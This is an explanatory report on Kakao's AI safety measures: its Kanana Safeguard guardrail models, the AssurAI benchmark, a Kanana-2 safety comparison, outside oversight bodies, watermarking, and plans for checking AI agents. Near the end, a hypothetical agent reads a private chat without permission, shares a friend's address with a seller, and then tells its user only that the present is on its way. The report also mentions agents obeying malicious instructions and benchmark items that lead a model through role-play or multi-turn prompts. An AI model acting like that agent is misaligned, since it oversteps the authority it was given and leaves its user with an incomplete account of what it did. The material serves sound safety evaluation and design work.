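In its ethics report, Kakao highlighted that the guardrail considers the surrounding conversation and reflects Korean conditions. An example in *AI’s self-protection system*, a chapter of Kakao's developer documentation, shows why context matters. A user asks how to steal a friend's belongings. The exchange is unsafe if the AI explains how, but safe if it refuses. A filter that looked only for forbidden words in the question would treat both exchanges the same way.

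On 27 May 2025, Kakao released three guardrail models under the name Kanana Safeguard. Anyone can download, modify and use them commercially. Kakao (2025) described this as the first open release of its kind by a Korean company.

| Model | What it reads | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | User messages and AI answers | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
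| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | User messages | Topics barred to minors, requests for professional advice, personal data, intellectual property |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | User messages | Attempts to manipulate the AI |

Kakao divided the work partly because detecting different risks requires different information. A user who asks whether soju, a Korean spirit, can disinfect a cut could be harmed by a wrong answer, so Siren flags the question before the AI replies. The danger of a remark about secretly photographing a test paper depends on the AI's reply, so the main model reads both the remark and the reply. Computing costs also mattered, because a guardrail has to run on every message. Kakao used models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for complex judgements and models with 2.1 billion for simpler ones. Each model returns only a short code that marks the text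 as safe or identifies the category of risk.

Preparing Korean data was the main difficulty in developing Safeguard-Prompt and took more than 90% of the development time. The public datasets that Kakao could use commercially were all in other languages. Machine translation changed the nuance of some examples so much that they no longer counted as attacks. Kakao used a language model to find these, then translated them again or deleted them. Its specialists wrote examples of the types that foreign datasets lacked, and a language model generated more.

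Kakao's release claims that Kanana Safeguard outperformed leading global models on Korean safety tasks, but it gives no figures. Featherless' *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a page from a company that hosts AI models, lists a score of 0.946 for the main model, ahead of Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The score is an F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that the model flags):

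F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Filters with the same F1 score can perform very differently. If the filter's precision is 99%, a score of 0.946 means its recall is about 90.6%, so it would miss about 94 of every 1,000 harmful messages. With 99% recall and 90.6% precision, it would miss only 10 but raise many more false alarms. The test set was also Kakao's own. If it follows Kakao's seven categories, it favours the one model that Kakao trained on them.

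Kakao said it tuned Safeguard-Prompt for precision at launch because it considered wrongly blocking an ordinary request a greater risk than letting an attack through. It relied on the main model to catch any harmful answer that an attack produced.

Kakao warns that "safe" means only that a text falls outside the categories a model covers. Featherless adds that the main model does not track context over several turns of conversation. It can judge a question together with its answer, but it may miss a danger that builds up over weeks, such as growing dependence on an assistant. Its seven categories also do not cover the leak of a private remark into a group chat, perhaps the most obvious risk of the Kanana app, so the design of the service has to protect against such leaks.

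On 25 June 2026, Kakao signed an agreement with the cloud computing company KT Cloud, according to 김 (2026), in *kt클라우드-카카오, 안전한 공공·금융 AI 만든다*. KT Cloud plans to start by connecting Kanana Safeguard to a platform for public-sector clients, where AI models look up documents before answering. It also plans to offer its customers Kakao's systems for safety evaluation and red-teaming. The agreement suggests that KT Cloud finds the guardrail useful, but it is too recent to show how well the guardrail works on the platform.

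### Who outside Kakao could check its decisions

The Personal Information Protection Commission has more power over Kakao than any other outside body. It can fine companies that break privacy law, and Kakao had asked it to review the Kanana app. But its authority is limited to personal data, so it could do little about an assistant that handled data lawfully but encouraged a lonely teenager to depend on it.

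South Korea's AI Safety Institute covers more subjects but has less power over Kakao. When the institute opened in November 2024, Kakao joined its consortium and signed a cooperation agreement alongside 24 companies, universities and research bodies. The members planned to develop and test a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks, much like the cycle Kakao had announced a month earlier. They also planned to work together on policy and international rules.

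The institute's director, Kim Myung-ju, said in a January 2025 interview with Asia Economy, *AI Safety Research Director*, that the institute would start building a risk management system that year with Kakao, Naver and LG AI Research. Kim also argued that even AI companies do not fully understand the dangers hidden in their systems, which is a good reason for outside testing.

Kakao has since evaluated AI services and technology jointly with the institute, and says this makes its results more reliable. The institute's staff may find faults that Kakao's own staff missed. But Kakao still decides whether to launch, and it has described no rule requiring it to follow the institute's findings. The institute was still building a national system for safety evaluation in October 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

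The external panel of July 2026 can only advise. Its members' expertise includes law, children's rights and international policy, and one heads a UNICEF centre. Lee reported that they held a kick-off meeting in June and their first regular meeting on 29 July. Kakao wants them to discuss the direction of its AI ethics standards over the rest of the year. If Kakao publishes their recommendations, outsiders will at least be able to see which ones it did not follow.

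Kakao also presented Kanana Safeguard on 27 August 2026 to the broadcasting and media regulator's council on protecting users of AI services. ZDNet Korea reporter 박수형 described a discussion among officials, companies and academics about guardrails and how government and industry should share the work. The council did not review Kakao's products.

### From hand scoring to AssurAI

As the number of models and services grew, Kakao moved from scoring by hand to its own evaluation platform, where it could test them under various controlled conditions. According to 박, development teams use the results as a reference, and Kakao keeps the logs to guide its plans. Because the results are not a requirement, a team can still ask for approval after a poor score.

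The platform uses two test datasets. Kakao designed one around its own services and Korean society. The other, AssurAI, is a public dataset that Kakao helped build with the research university KAIST, the Telecommunications Technology Association and other partners. Lim, Han and colleagues (2025), who built the dataset, argue in *AssurAI* that most safety tests are in English and miss risks specific to Korea.

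The 35 risk factors were chosen from two existing classifications for their international importance, their relevance to Korean society and their suitability for test questions. They range from weapons and fraud to over-reliance on AI and the loss of users' autonomy. The last two are the subjects of Kakao's tenth principle.

Experts at five research laboratories wrote the first 10% of the items as examples, and crowdworkers produced the rest. Three people labelled each item independently, and a team of specialists checked for errors and bias. The set has 11,480 items across text, images, video and audio. Some are plain questions, while others give the AI a role to play or lead it towards a risky subject over several turns.

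Kakao tried the dataset on commercial models and reported the results, which the other partners used to improve the dataset. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads Kakao's AI Safety team, co-wrote the paper.

### The Kanana-2 comparison

On 18 August 2026, Kakao published a safety comparison of two small language models, which it had released openly on 28 July. It ran the test on its own platform, comparing each model with one from Google and one from Alibaba of similar size. Asia Economy's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gives these overall scores, where higher is safer:

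| Kakao model | Kanana-2 | Google Gemma | Alibaba Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Kanana-2-3B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kakao used AssurAI and had an AI model grade the answers against fixed criteria. It combined the 35 risk factors into five groups. *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다* (변, 2026) lists them as social risk, sexual content and child protection, crime, violence, and violations of rights. According to Open Source For You, the smaller Kanana model led on crime, and the larger one led on violations of rights and on sexual content and child protection. None of the groups isolates over-reliance, one of the main risks of a personal assistant, so even the group scores give little information about it.

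Press reports listed AssurAI as having 9,560 items, 1,920 fewer than in the paper, without explaining the difference. Kakao may have left out items that a text model cannot answer.

Kanana's lead over Alibaba's models is large, at 0.12 and 0.08, but its lead over Google's smaller model is only 0.02. Even that smaller gap is probably not due to chance in which questions were chosen. If the score is the share of safe answers, the standard error of the difference over 9,560 questions is about 0.007, roughly a third of the gap. Systematic bias is harder to rule out. Kakao helped write the test, chose the competitors, ran the platform and announced the result, and a grading model that scored Kanana's style of refusal slightly higher could produce a gap of that size. An outside laboratory could check this by repeating the test with a different grader, since the dataset and the Kanana models are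 public.

Read the same way, a score of 0.70 means three in ten answers failed. The questions are meant to provoke failures, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. Still, Kakao published no minimum score that a model had to reach, and the larger model did no better than the smaller one.

Kim described the test as an effort to check the models in advance, although Kakao published the scores three weeks after releasing the models. Kakao said it would extend routine pre-release safety tests to all its public models, and that the tests would also cover AI agents and models that handle images and sound. The August test was therefore a start on the regular testing the initiative calls for.

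### The AI Basic Act and watermarks

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026 and made some of Kakao's voluntary commitments legally binding. For consumer services like Kakao's, the most immediate duties are to tell users beforehand that a service uses AI and to label what the AI generates. The Act also has categories for "advanced" and "high-impact" AI, but Kim Myung-ju said in the January 2025 interview that the criteria for both still had to be worked out.

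Kakao responded with an internal transparency guideline that stresses advance notice and labelling. It also gives its teams guidance on developing generative AI services and on using AI safely in software development.

Kakao also adopted SynthID, a Google DeepMind technology that places an invisible watermark in AI-generated material. Since September 2026 it has applied the watermark to Kanana Template, a feature that makes AI videos from photos people exchange in KakaoTalk. The choice of feature is sensible, because people can easily make a fake video from a friend's photo and share it in a messenger.

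Software can detect the watermark, but viewers cannot see it, so a person who receives the video in a chat still needs a visible label. In the Seoul AI Business Pledge of May 2024, Kakao promised to work towards methods that let users recognize AI-generated content. The watermark is a concrete step towards this, though it came more than two years later and 박 mentions only this feature.

### Version 2.0 and AI agents

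Kim Kyung-hoon presented version 2.0 of the initiative on 13 October 2026 at if(kakao)26. It keeps the ethical principles and the risk management cycle of the first version. The main addition is a classification that divides three types of risk into five risks, and those into twelve detailed ones. Kakao is preparing test scenarios for each risk and guidelines on technical measures against it. 박's article gives these numbers but does not name the risks.

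Naver's framework sorts the risks of its AI services into 110 detailed items, according to 유. A list of twelve risks with a good test for each would protect users more than a list of 110 without good tests.

In another talk that day, Ha Jin-hwa, now a senior manager in AI safety at Kakao, divided AI risk management into five areas: who has control, what goal the AI pursues, what permissions it has, what resources it consults, and how it interacts with others. These may correspond to the five risks in version 2.0, but 박 does not connect them.

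Both speakers explained why Kakao needed to go beyond checking answers. Kim said it is enough to look at what a chatbot says, but an agent needs a check at every step to detect whether it has exceeded the authority its user gave it. Ha added that an answer can be normal while the chain of actions around it is faulty.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a friend a birthday present for up to 50,000 won. The agent looks for ideas in a private chat it has no permission to open, chooses a scarf for 45,000 won, and gives the friend's address to a seller. It then politely tells the user that the present is on its way. Kanana Safeguard would not flag that message as harmful, because the agent's faults were reading the private chat and sharing the address.

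Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent stays within its authority 99% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a violation only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Testing only single steps would therefore make the agent look more reliable than it is on long tasks.

Agents also weaken the reasoning behind the 2025 guardrail. Another model checked the answer before the user saw it, so Kakao could accept that Safeguard-Prompt would miss some attacks. But an agent that obeys a malicious instruction may make a payment or send a message before it writes an answer.

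Ha proposes that teams decide at the design stage which data and permissions each action needs and where a person must supervise, then test against those limits before launch. To support this, Kakao has drafted two standards. "Spirit" lists the criteria for judging a service: safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user autonomy, and transparency and reliability. "Norma" turns those criteria into steps for daily work and draws on the three values and seven principles of South Korea's national AI ethics standards.

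They come with a new checklist that matches controls to each service's type and risk, whereas the 2024 core checklist applied the same seven items to every service. The new checklist also helps teams settle conflicts between control and ease of use, such as how often an agent should stop to ask for permission. If Kakao adopts it in this form, it will correct one of the clearest weaknesses in the company's earlier rules.

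On 13 October, Spirit, Norma and the checklist were still in the final stage of internal and external review. Kakao said it was already operating version 2.0, and its evaluation platform and staff guidelines were in use. But the step-by-step checks that Kim called necessary for agents were not yet in Kakao's services. Kim promised to build and deploy them as soon as possible but gave no date.
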